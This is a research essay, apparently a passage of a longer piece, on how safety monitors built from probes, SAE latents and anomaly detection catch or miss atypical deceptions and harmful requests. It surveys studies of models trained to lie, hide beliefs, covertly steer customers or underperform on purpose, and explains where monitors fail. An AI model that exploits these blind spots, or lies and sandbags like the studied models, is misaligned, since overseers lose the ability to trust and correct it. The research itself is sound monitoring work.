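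Finding a "flightless" child shared by different birds would still support shared deviations if it passed the switching-off test proposed earlier, because the design doesn't require birds to share one. Cao and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that children of the same parent were active together less than 3 per cent of the time. Most children therefore seem to mark alternative cases of the parent, such as different kinds of company, rather than attributes that one case could combine.

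### Does the model know this entity?

Some latents track neither a category nor an ordinary attribute but whether the model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each latent by

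share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

and looked for latents that scored well on all four types. The best were in the middle layers. One was active on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another, found by reversing the score, was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

These latents affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even declined to say where LeBron James was born. When they removed that latent's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" latent reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent a birth date for a player who doesn't exist. The SAE was trained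 on the base model, so chat training seems to have reused a signal the base model already had.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, which is far outside normal use. Removing the direction doesn't have this problem. Strengthening random latents in the same way provided a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The "unknown" latent also reduced attention from later parts of the model to the entity's name, where they normally pick up facts about it. This suggests that a signal of familiarity could help set the weights in Kapatsinski's average of an entity's own record and its category's default. To test this, a researcher could strengthen the "unknown" latent on "penguin" in a base model, which is less likely to refuse, and ask whether penguins fly. If the model switched to "yes" but still answered that penguins have feathers, it would have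 lost the exception while keeping the default. If it got both wrong, the intervention had probably just damaged the model's knowledge of penguins.

### What do single neurons respond to?

Every dictionary discussed so far is a separate network, so its gaps and hierarchies may come from the dictionary rather than the model. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model. Each neuron computes a single number from the activation vector and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, back to the vector. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but two groups challenged this view in late 2026.

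In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated in October that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Some neurons respond most strongly to a particular person or thing. One responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. An exemplar model would predict that the response weakens gradually as similarity decreases, but a neuron that added up several attributes of the Titanic would show the same pattern.

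Cammarata also trained an image model in a wide range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, except that the model itself changes size rather than a dictionary trained on it. Whether a model has a general unit for a category may therefore depend on its size. The percentages are rough, as Cammarata says, because they depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses one includes.

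*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, Goodfire, supports a more moderate version of this claim. It found that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have one dominant function, though some are mixed. For example, a neuron for Colorado occasionally has to do with tornadoes. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

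Even so, a model is unlikely to represent a penguin with a single neuron. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest did (21.5 per cent compared with 37.9 per cent), but about twenty times as many neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

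Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. This fits poorly with an identity view in which each individual has an entirely separate record, because the program and the evangelist share a neuron. It fits well with neurons representing attribute values or deviations that several entities share.

The same approach could find the neurons that make "fly" less likely after "penguins can". Researchers could test for a shared deviation by switching those neurons off and asking the model about ostriches and tortoises, as proposed earlier for SAE latents.

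## What would a safety monitor miss under each picture?

Some deceptions are more typical than others. A typical deception is a false statement. A misleading truth is less typical because it contains nothing false, but it is still clearly deceptive, just as a penguin is clearly a bird even though it doesn't fly. A monitor is a probe or SAE latent that flags things like deception in a model's activations. Developers can train it only on the kinds of deception they have thought of, so it matters whether it will also catch other kinds.

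### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that a deceptive text of kind i has the activation vector

xᵢ = s + kᵢ

where all deceptions share s, and kᵢ is specific to one kind, such as false statements, omissions or misleading truths. Let s have a squared length of 0.3 and each kᵢ a squared length of 0.7, with all of them at right angles to one another, and put honest text at the origin. Nobody has measured these numbers in a real model.

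A prototype monitor averages the deceptions in its training data. With n kinds in equal numbers, the average is

p = s + (k₁ + … + kₙ)/n

and the monitor scores a text by its dot product with p. A kind from the training data scores 0.3 + 0.7/n, and a new kind scores 0.3, because only s contributes. If the threshold is halfway between honest text and the trained kinds, the monitor catches the new kind when

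0.3 > 0.15 + 0.35/n

which requires n to be at least 3. The last column of the table adds random noise to every text, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction.

| Kinds in training | Score of a trained kind | Threshold | Score of a new kind | New-kind texts caught, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 68% |
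| 5 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.185 | 0.30 | 97% |

A monitor trained only on false statements also needs training examples of other kinds of deception, which reduce the part of p that is specific to false statements. Adding a thousand more false statements would not help.

The monitor in the first row fails because of its threshold, since even this monitor usually ranks new deceptions above honest text. Researchers often measure ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random deceptive text above a random honest one (0.5 is chance). The AUROC for the new kind would be 0.98, although the monitor catches only 2 per cent of such texts. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch 93 per cent of them, but would also falsely flag 7 per cent of honest texts.

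An exemplar monitor stores the training texts and compares each new text with them. Suppose the similarity between two texts is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between them. Two different kinds of deception differ by kᵢ − kⱼ, which has a squared length of 1.4, so their similarity is 0.25. A new kind of deception is at a squared distance of 1 from honest text, so that similarity is 0.37. If the monitor compares a text's average similarity to deceptive texts with its average similarity to honest ones, it misses the new kind, however many other kinds it has stored. The same holds for any similarity formula that decreases with distance, because every stored deception is further from the new kind than honest text is.

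A monitor that used only s would give every kind of deception the same score, 0.3, and catch them all. But the training data can't fully separate s from the average of the kᵢ, because every deception in it has the same amount of both. The best estimate of s is the direction of p, whose cosine with s is 0.55 when the training data contains one kind of deception, 0.75 with three kinds and 0.90 with ten.

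### What if the model itself stores prototypes or exemplars?

Both monitors in the illustration read the same vectors, so their different mistakes come from their rules, not from how the model represents deception. The hypotheses about the model matter because they predict what the vectors will have in common.

If the model stores a prototype of deception plus deviations, something like s should exist, and the model should use it. A monitor trained on varied deceptions should then generalise well. It would be weakest on kinds of deception whose deviations cancel part of the prototype. For example, a typical deception involves a false statement, so the deviation for a misleading but true statement would cancel that part of the prototype.

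On the exemplar view, deceptions need not share a common component. A monitor should catch cases close to its training examples and miss distant ones, and training it on another kind of deception should mainly improve detection of similar kinds. The monitor would do worst under the identity view. If each deceptive scheme had its own unrelated vector, the shared component s would be zero and a new scheme would score the same as honest text.

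On the attribute-only view, a monitor can generalise to new kinds of deception even if no attribute is common to all of them. Suppose each kind has two of three independent attributes, A, B and C. A monitor trained on AB and BC learns their average, (0.5, 1, 0.5). Both trained kinds score 1.5, so a threshold halfway between 0 and that score is 0.75. The new kind AC scores 1 and triggers the alarm, but a kind with two other attributes, D and E, would score 0. This view predicts that monitors will catch new combinations of familiar attributes and miss deceptions with unfamiliar ones.

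The closest real counterpart to s + kᵢ comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues' *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They trained a probe on several kinds of truth and lying at once, removed the direction it used from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. Repeating this several times gave them a set of directions that worked across all the kinds. They then removed directions shared by only some kinds and trained a separate probe on each kind using the remainder. These probes performed well on their own kind and close to chance on the others.

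General and specific directions both exist in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the study. The probes that found the general directions had examples of every kind of deception, so the result doesn't show that these directions would catch an unseen kind. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, most specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, by 0.05 in log-probability on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. This is weak evidence against the model using a prototype of truth or deception. But the test asked only factual questions, and the general direction also had to cover sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user against its own earlier answer.

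A monitor based on a single SAE latent can also miss cases because of the SAE's dictionary. If a common kind of deception has its own latent, the general "deception" latent may stay inactive on it, an effect called absorption.

### Correlated directions and uneven noise

The kᵢ in the illustration are at right angles, but real ones may not be. If the cosine between any two of them is c, a new kind scores 0.3 + 0.7c. If c is above 0.29, the prototype and exemplar monitors both catch the other kinds after training on one. If c is below −0.43, a new kind scores lower than honest text.

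Ying and colleagues found this kind of reversal when they told a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on these "lies" had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance.

Overlap with harmless text causes false alarms. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes often flag fiction and role-play. In the illustration, a monitor trained only on false statements would flag a story whose dot product with s + k₁ is above 0.5, even if the story deceived nobody.

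Random variation among texts changes the exemplar monitor's result only if honest texts vary more than deceptive ones. If every text varies by the same amount in random directions, both average similarities shrink by the same factor and the monitor still misses the new kind of deception. Suppose the random part has an average squared length of v for honest texts and u for deceptive ones. The squared distance from a new deception is then about 1 + u + v to an honest text and 1.4 + 2u to a stored deception. Once v exceeds u by more than 0.4, the stored deceptions are closer and the monitor catches the new one. Honest text is probably more varied than any developer's collection of deceptions, so the exemplar monitor may do better than the illustration suggests.

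Real noise is also much stronger in some directions than in others. In Ying and colleagues' data, nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can therefore point in different directions and still score texts alike, if they differ mainly in dimensions where the texts hardly vary. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56 per cent of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while a version that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it explained 98 per cent. A small cosine between a probe for false statements and one for omissions is therefore poor evidence that a monitor for one will miss the other.

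### The difference between means and the best separating direction

A prototype monitor uses the difference between the average deceptive text and the average honest one. Many monitors instead use logistic regression, which fits a direction to best separate the two groups. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why these directions can differ even with unlimited data. In its example, truth has a direction θₜ. An unrelated feature has a direction θ_f that is not at right angles to θₜ, and true and false statements vary equally along it.

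With invented numbers, let θₜ = (1, 0) and θ_f = (0.8, 0.6), and let a statement's vector be

x = ±θₜ + f θ_f

with a plus sign for true statements and a minus sign for false ones. The strength f of the other feature, say how much a text resembles fiction, varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the class means points along θₜ, because the fiction feature averages out. But a probe that reads along θₜ gets ±1 + 0.8f, so a strong fiction feature can reverse its verdict, and it is wrong about 11 per cent of the time. Logistic regression moves towards w = (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to θ_f. Along w, every true statement scores 0.6 and every false one −0.6, so the probe makes no mistakes.

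Steering is a different task, in which a researcher adds a direction to the activations to change what the model does. Adding θₜ changes only truth. But

w = 1.67 θₜ − 1.33 θ_f

so adding w makes the model treat a statement as truer and also as much less like fiction. The best direction for detection avoids interference from other features, while the best one for steering avoids changing them.

Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding directions to Llama 2's activations for false statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treats false statements as it treats true ones. With training data about cities, the direction from the difference between means scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model, while the direction from logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

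Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions in three newer models:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the two class means, Σ is the within-class covariance, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference between means, while a small λ corrects more fully for the variation within classes. The comparison of steering effects used strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction could appear more effective just because it was applied more strongly.

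The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference between means. The best steering direction was closer to the difference between means in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference between means. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference between means.

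The choice also matters less when the classes are easy to separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 between the two directions for compassion in two models. For honesty, the similarity was 0.94 in one model and 0.80 in the other, where honest and dishonest texts overlapped more.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found the usual division in Llama 3.1 8B for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations. Logistic regression was better at detecting both in new kinds of text, and the difference between means was better at steering. The order reversed for sycophancy. The replies in that dataset differed mainly in their last word, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference. The best detector used the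 class means at the last token, but steering with that direction was not tested, so the reversal may be weak evidence about the two methods.

Their "steering" experiment measured whether the model judged an existing conversation to be deceptive, but steering hardly made the model's own text more deceptive.

For detection, logistic regression is usually the better choice when new texts resemble the training texts, but it may not be for a new kind of deception. In the first illustration, it would find the same direction as the prototype monitor, because p already gives all the trained kinds the same score. Logistic regression can correct for variation in its training data, but that data doesn't show which part of the trained kinds a new kind will share.

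### Looking for anything unusual

Another approach is to model normal behaviour and flag departures from it, which requires no examples of deception. The simplest version stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of activations on trusted text and flags a new activation vector x when its squared Mahalanobis distance

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

is large. This is a prototype of normal text, with each deviation measured against how much normal text varies in that direction. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, compared it with plain distance from the mean, using vectors from text-embedding models. For separating toxic texts from safe ones, the AUROC was 0.944 with the covariance and 0.733 without it.

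In the first illustration, every kind of deception is at the same distance from honest text, so an anomaly monitor is equally likely to catch new and familiar kinds. However, noise affects it more because it measures deviation in every direction. With 4,000 dimensions and the same noise of 0.1 in each, noise contributes about 40 to a text's squared distance from the mean, give or take 0.9, while deception adds only 1. A monitor with false alarms on 5 per cent of honest texts would catch about 30 per cent of deceptions. In 100 dimensions it would catch nearly all of them, if those dimensions included the ones that deception affects.

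Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, use SAE latents to reduce the number of dimensions. They group safe texts into clusters and measure how far a new text is from the nearest cluster's average, so their monitor has many prototypes of safe text instead of one. One version counts only the latents that are most often active on safe text. In five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the best anomaly method for each model caught 46 to 73 per cent of unsafe texts at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A probe trained on labelled unsafe texts caught 91 to 96 per cent, but it would lose the advantage of that training on an unfamiliar kind of harm.

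Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate produces a lot of false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose one text in 10,000 is deceptive and a monitor catches 70 per cent of deceptive texts. Among a million texts, it would catch 70 deceptive ones and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

The false-alarm rate can also rise sharply when honest users do something new. The methods in Chen and colleagues' study raised false alarms 12 to 92 per cent of the time on two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the training data. Adjusting the scores for each cluster, using 1 per cent of the unsafe texts and 1 per cent of the new harmless ones, reduced this to at most 4.1 per cent. The adjustment works because unsafe and new harmless texts tend to fall into different clusters. But it relies on examples of where unsafe texts fall, so the monitor could miss a new kind of deception that fell into the same clusters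 as harmless texts.

Ganguly and colleagues report much lower false alarm rates, including 2 per cent while catching 95 per cent of the texts in one collection of offensive language. Their safe test texts came from the same collections as their training texts, which makes false alarms less likely.

Developers can combine an anomaly monitor with an ordinary safety classifier and flag any text that either one flags. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, found that this raised detection of unfamiliar failures from 39 to 45 per cent. To measure false alarms, they included safe conversations made unusual by translation into Swahili. They suggest adding such harmless anomalies to the training data as they turn up, so that the monitor stops flagging them.

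A more ambitious proposal is to look for unusual reasons behind a model's output instead of unusual texts. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a camera watching a diamond in a vault. The images normally show the diamond because it is there, and an alarm should go off when they show it for some other reason, such as tampering with the camera. Such a monitor could ignore Swahili text if the model was answering honestly for its usual reasons.

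Finding those reasons inside a language model is much harder than measuring distances. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests simpler substitutes, including Mahalanobis distance from trusted activations and the number of active SAE latents that were never active on trusted text. Both measures can respond to an unfamiliar language or topic as easily as to an unfamiliar motive.

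## Do monitors for deception and harmful content fail on atypical cases?

Deception monitors often miss kinds of lies that were not in their training data, although recent monitors trained on more varied data miss fewer. Monitors for harmful requests seem to work better on unfamiliar material. Some reported failures have little to do with atypical cases, because the monitor was responding to the wording of a reply or the model may not have been lying.

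Research on deception monitors usually starts from a linear probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They trained it to tell whether a model stating simple facts had been instructed to be honest or to deceive. They then tested it on quite different deceptions, such as concealing insider trading, and reported catching at least 96 per cent of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2 per cent.

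That is still a good result for a probe trained only on plain statements, and it suggests that these deceptions have something in common. But researchers usually set the 1 per cent false-alarm rate using ordinary answers to instructions. The rate could be higher for honest answers in a situation that invites lying.

### New kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. They also trained separate probes for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, using a different instruction to deceive for each kind.

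| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic instruction to deceive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure overstates performance because each probe was selected using its results on the dataset it was tested on. However, probes trained on examples from the test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Unless those probes relied on dataset-specific shortcuts, the activations contained the relevant information and the generic probe used the wrong direction.

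The kind of deception in the training data affected probe performance much more than its subject did. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 per cent. So adding lies about history to a training set of lies about whales would probably help little.

The specialised probes also fell into groups. Those for white lies, exaggeration, evasion, forgery and two other kinds gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. The probe for partial truths, the closest of the 16 to a misleading truth, belonged to a looser group with overt lies and concealment (0.53). The probe for counterfeits formed its own group. This pattern looks more like several attributes that different deceptions share than a single prototype of deception or a separate representation for every scheme.

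Ying and colleagues found a similar mixture in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four, but was close to chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each as the best individual probe, so training on one kind of lie can miss the general directions described earlier. Those directions count against the identity view, though they could belong to a prototype or be attributes.

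Sycophantic lies were less atypical before chat training. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. So how atypical a lie is for a monitor can depend on how developers trained the model.

Varied training data doesn't always help. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, then tested the probes on four datasets from Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues' (2025) large collection of lies and honest answers. No single kind of training lie was best on all four datasets, and the mixture was never best. The mixture may have been at a disadvantage because there were 1,000 training examples in total, so it would have had only about a third as many of each kind. Three kinds of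 lie may also be too few for variety to help.

The next table shows how a probe trained on fabrications performed on Mistral Small 24B. Moustafa and colleagues don't give false-alarm rates, but their figures imply a minimum. A monitor that catches a share t of lies and flags a share f of honest answers must have an AUROC of at least t(1 − f).

| Kind of lie | AUROC | Lies caught | False alarms, at least |
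|---|---|---|---|
| About the model itself, such as claiming to be human | 0.84 | 99% | 15% |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 0% |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.31 | 76% | 59% |
| Denying knowledge of a dangerous answer | 0.13 | 0% | 0% |

The probe caught 76 per cent of the lies, but it must also have flagged most of the honest answers. In the last row, it consistently gave the lies higher honesty scores than the honest answers.

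### The lie or its wording?

In that last dataset, the model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although tests have shown that it does. The benchmark's own probe had the same problem on Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.12. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents such denials and fabrications in opposite ways. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) provides grounds for a more mundane explanation.

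Of the 139 lies from Llama in this dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge, while few of the honest answers were. A detector that only checked whether a reply denied knowledge would have an AUROC of 0.916. One that treated denials as a sign of honesty would have an AUROC of 0.084, close to the probe's 0.12. The probe may have been responding to wording. Its training data contained statements of fact but no denials of this sort.

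To remove this effect, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They used this comparison to test an approach that Mahadik and Skapars proposed in 2026, in which the model plays deceptive and honest characters. If v is a character's average activation vector, the monitor's direction is

d = mean of v over deceptive characters − mean of v over honest characters

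Work on persona vectors (2025) and the Assistant Axis (2026) had already identified activation directions for character traits and archetypes. This monitor doesn't depend on treating the default assistant as a prototype and other characters as deviations from it. Subtracting the default assistant's vector from every v shifts both means by the same amount, so d stays the same. Even a perfect monitor of this kind therefore wouldn't show that a model represents characters as deviations from its default assistant.

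The original eight deceptive characters lied by controlling what they disclosed, and none denied knowing things. At the layer the benchmark uses, the direction derived from them had an AUROC of 0.148 on denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues added four characters who deny what they know, along with six honest ones. The new direction ranked these lies better, but mainly because it responded to the wording of denials. When all the replies were identical, the main persona directions did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen, barely reached the top of the random range in Gemma, and clearly exceeded it only once, in Mistral.

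On the benchmark as a whole, the expanded direction did better, and at the middle layer it ranked lies more accurately than probes trained on a single dataset in three of four models. But adding randomly chosen characters to the original set could improve the direction by as much, so the choice of characters may not explain the gain. In Llama, once denials of dangerous knowledge were left out, a probe trained on all the other datasets together did as well as the expanded direction, with both scoring about 0.92.

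Al Zami and colleagues also looked for a direction for knowing the answer. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denials as the model's replies to both sets and took the difference between the average activation vectors. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, did so narrowly in a third, and failed in a fourth. Differences between the questions may have contributed, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95 per cent of the time. A second version with better matched questions met all the criteria they had set in advance, though the classifier could still tell those sets apart 86 per cent of the time.

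This result fits the attribute-only view, which treats such a lie as a combination of two attributes, knowing the answer and denying knowing it. But a model also lies if it claims to know something it doesn't. A weighted sum of "knows" and "denies" can't be high for both of these lies and low for both honest alternatives, so adding attribute directions can't detect every lie about knowledge.

These monitors are also not ready for uses that allow few false alarms. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, setting thresholds separately for each dataset to flag 1 per cent of its honest answers. No detector caught more than 47 per cent of lies in any model.

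### Was the model lying?

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. For example, they trained one to assume its user was female but deny knowing the user's gender. They compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie, setting each threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers. The table shows medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
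|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. If the false-alarm rate on these tests were also 1 per cent, the first probe's detection rate would have fallen from 71 to 5 per cent. The probe's AUROC fell much less, so part of the failure comes from its threshold rather than its direction.

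Cooney and colleagues also used prompts to make ordinary models hide the user's gender, which helps separate the causes. The first probe still did poorly, so it seems to have had trouble with this kind of lie. The follow-up probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of its drop.

Wrong labels are a more basic problem. A model that learns to deny a fact isn't lying if it doesn't believe the fact, and Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs in seven families of existing models. One model that other researchers trained to treat its user as female still assumed a male user 23 per cent of the time in unrelated tasks. Cooney and colleagues' own versions acted on the hidden belief about gender in 60 and 78 per cent of cases, for instance when choosing French word endings. When testing the detectors, they discarded replies whose written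 reasoning gave no clear sign of the belief. This makes the labels more reliable but favours detectors that read the reasoning. A language model judge did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

The main evidence that monitors can generalise comes from *Telling FIBS* by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), who trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehood, nearly all of them recognisable from the transcript alone. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens. They tested it on seven models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie and one they had trained themselves, asking after each denial whether the model had responded truthfully. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid the user's gender.

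The variety of the training data may be the reason. The lies Cooney and colleagues used to train their follow-up probe were all about which country a city is in. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the probes also differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes kept getting better at detecting sabotage by AI agents as the training data grew. However, even their smallest training sets drew on all 28 families, so that experiment measured the effect of quantity, not variety.

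The follow-up question may also turn atypical lies into typical ones, because answering "yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?" is a plain false statement whatever form the first lie took. The model's own probabilities for admitting or denying the lie were about as informative as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The follow-up question might not work for misleading truths, since a model could sincerely say that it had responded truthfully. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition, so their results don't cover the most atypical deceptions.

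Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a model they had trained to lie. It steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so, but behaves like the original model with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the probe caught 94 per cent of denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. This could be a serious failure of generalisation, or the denials to free users may not be lies, because the model has no such goal when it talks to them. Hollinsworth and colleagues favour the second explanation. They reach a similar conclusion about a model that deliberately does badly at maths. Its denials were hard to detect (AUROC 0.63) until the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which raised the AUROC to 0.93.

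### Do SAE latents generalise better?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether monitors built on SAE latents ignore accidental features of their training data, as one might hope given that researchers can usually read what a latent represents. It used 113 classification tasks and changed the test data in eight of them, for instance by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On the changed data, logistic regression on the full activations often did better than logistic regression on SAE latents.

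One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French text it scored 0.64, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Probes on the full activations generally performed better after such changes, so the failure probably comes from the dictionary, not the model. A "deception" latent could miss translated lies for the same reason. Removing latents that looked irrelevant raised the AUROC on changed data by only 0.02 and 0.05 in two tasks, so accidental features weren't the main problem.

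Moustafa and colleagues compared the two approaches on lies, using Gemma 2 27B. Across their four datasets, logistic regression averaged 0.50 on the full activations and 0.48 on SAE latents. It failed on both, so the latents did not cause the failure here.

Two of Kantamneni and colleagues' other examples show how a dataset can make a monitor look better or worse than it is. In a widely used collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a latent for bad grammar agreed with the language models more often than logistic regression did. Under the original labels, many of the latent's correct answers would have counted as errors. In a collection of human and AI writing, a latent that was mostly active on punctuation scored 0.82. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the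 human ones with a space. A monitor that relied on this difference would fail on text with different endings, even if the writing was typical.

### Harmful requests

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, compute the mean activation vector of harmful prompts and of safe prompts at each layer. They classify a new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance to each mean, combining the results from several layers. Both classes use the same covariance matrix, so at any one layer this nearest-prototype rule is again a linear probe, and its success doesn't show that the model stores prototypes. With Llama 3.1 8B and only the last layer, correcting for covariance raised the average F1 score from 77.2 to 86.3. Using several layers raised it further to 88.3.

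Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained this monitor on one collection of prompts. Its F1 score was 88.0 on new prompts from that collection and averaged 88.3 on seven others, so there was no overall drop on unfamiliar data. Individual scores ranged from 69 to almost 100, but a low score needn't mean that the monitor recognised fewer harmful prompts, because F1 also depends on how common harmful prompts are. For example, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of harmful prompts and flags 5 per cent of safe ones has an F1 score of 92 if half of all prompts are harmful, but 70 if only 7 per cent are.

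They report a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent on harmless prompts. When Llama refused every prompt that the monitor flagged, successful attacks fell from 36 to 16 per cent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.5 to 5.9 per cent. These prompts came from the same collection as the training data.

Monitors may generalise better across harmful requests than across lies because harmful requests have more in common with each other. Chat models also learn to refuse them, which could give their representations a shared component. Consistent with this, the gap in monitor performance between familiar and unfamiliar datasets was larger in base models than in chat models, the opposite of what Ying and colleagues found for sycophancy. But a new collection of prompts doesn't necessarily contain new kinds of harm, so a stricter test would leave one kind, such as fraud, out of the training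 data, as the deception studies do with kinds of lie.

### Prototypes built into a model

All these monitors read a model that someone else trained in the usual way. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, instead build prototypes into the output layer. Their models rewrite each final activation vector z as

z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r

where each p is a learned prototype, each a is its strength, and r is whatever the prototypes leave out. Only a limited number of prototypes can be active at once, and their strengths can't be negative. If W is the matrix of unembedding vectors, the scores for the next token are

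Wz = a₁Wp₁ + a₂Wp₂ + … + Wr

so each active prototype makes a separate contribution to every score. Training pulls the prototypes towards real activation vectors, which makes each one the centre of a group of similar contexts. The models have up to 1.6 billion parameters, and their average accuracy is at worst 2.5 percentage points below that of ordinary models of the same size.

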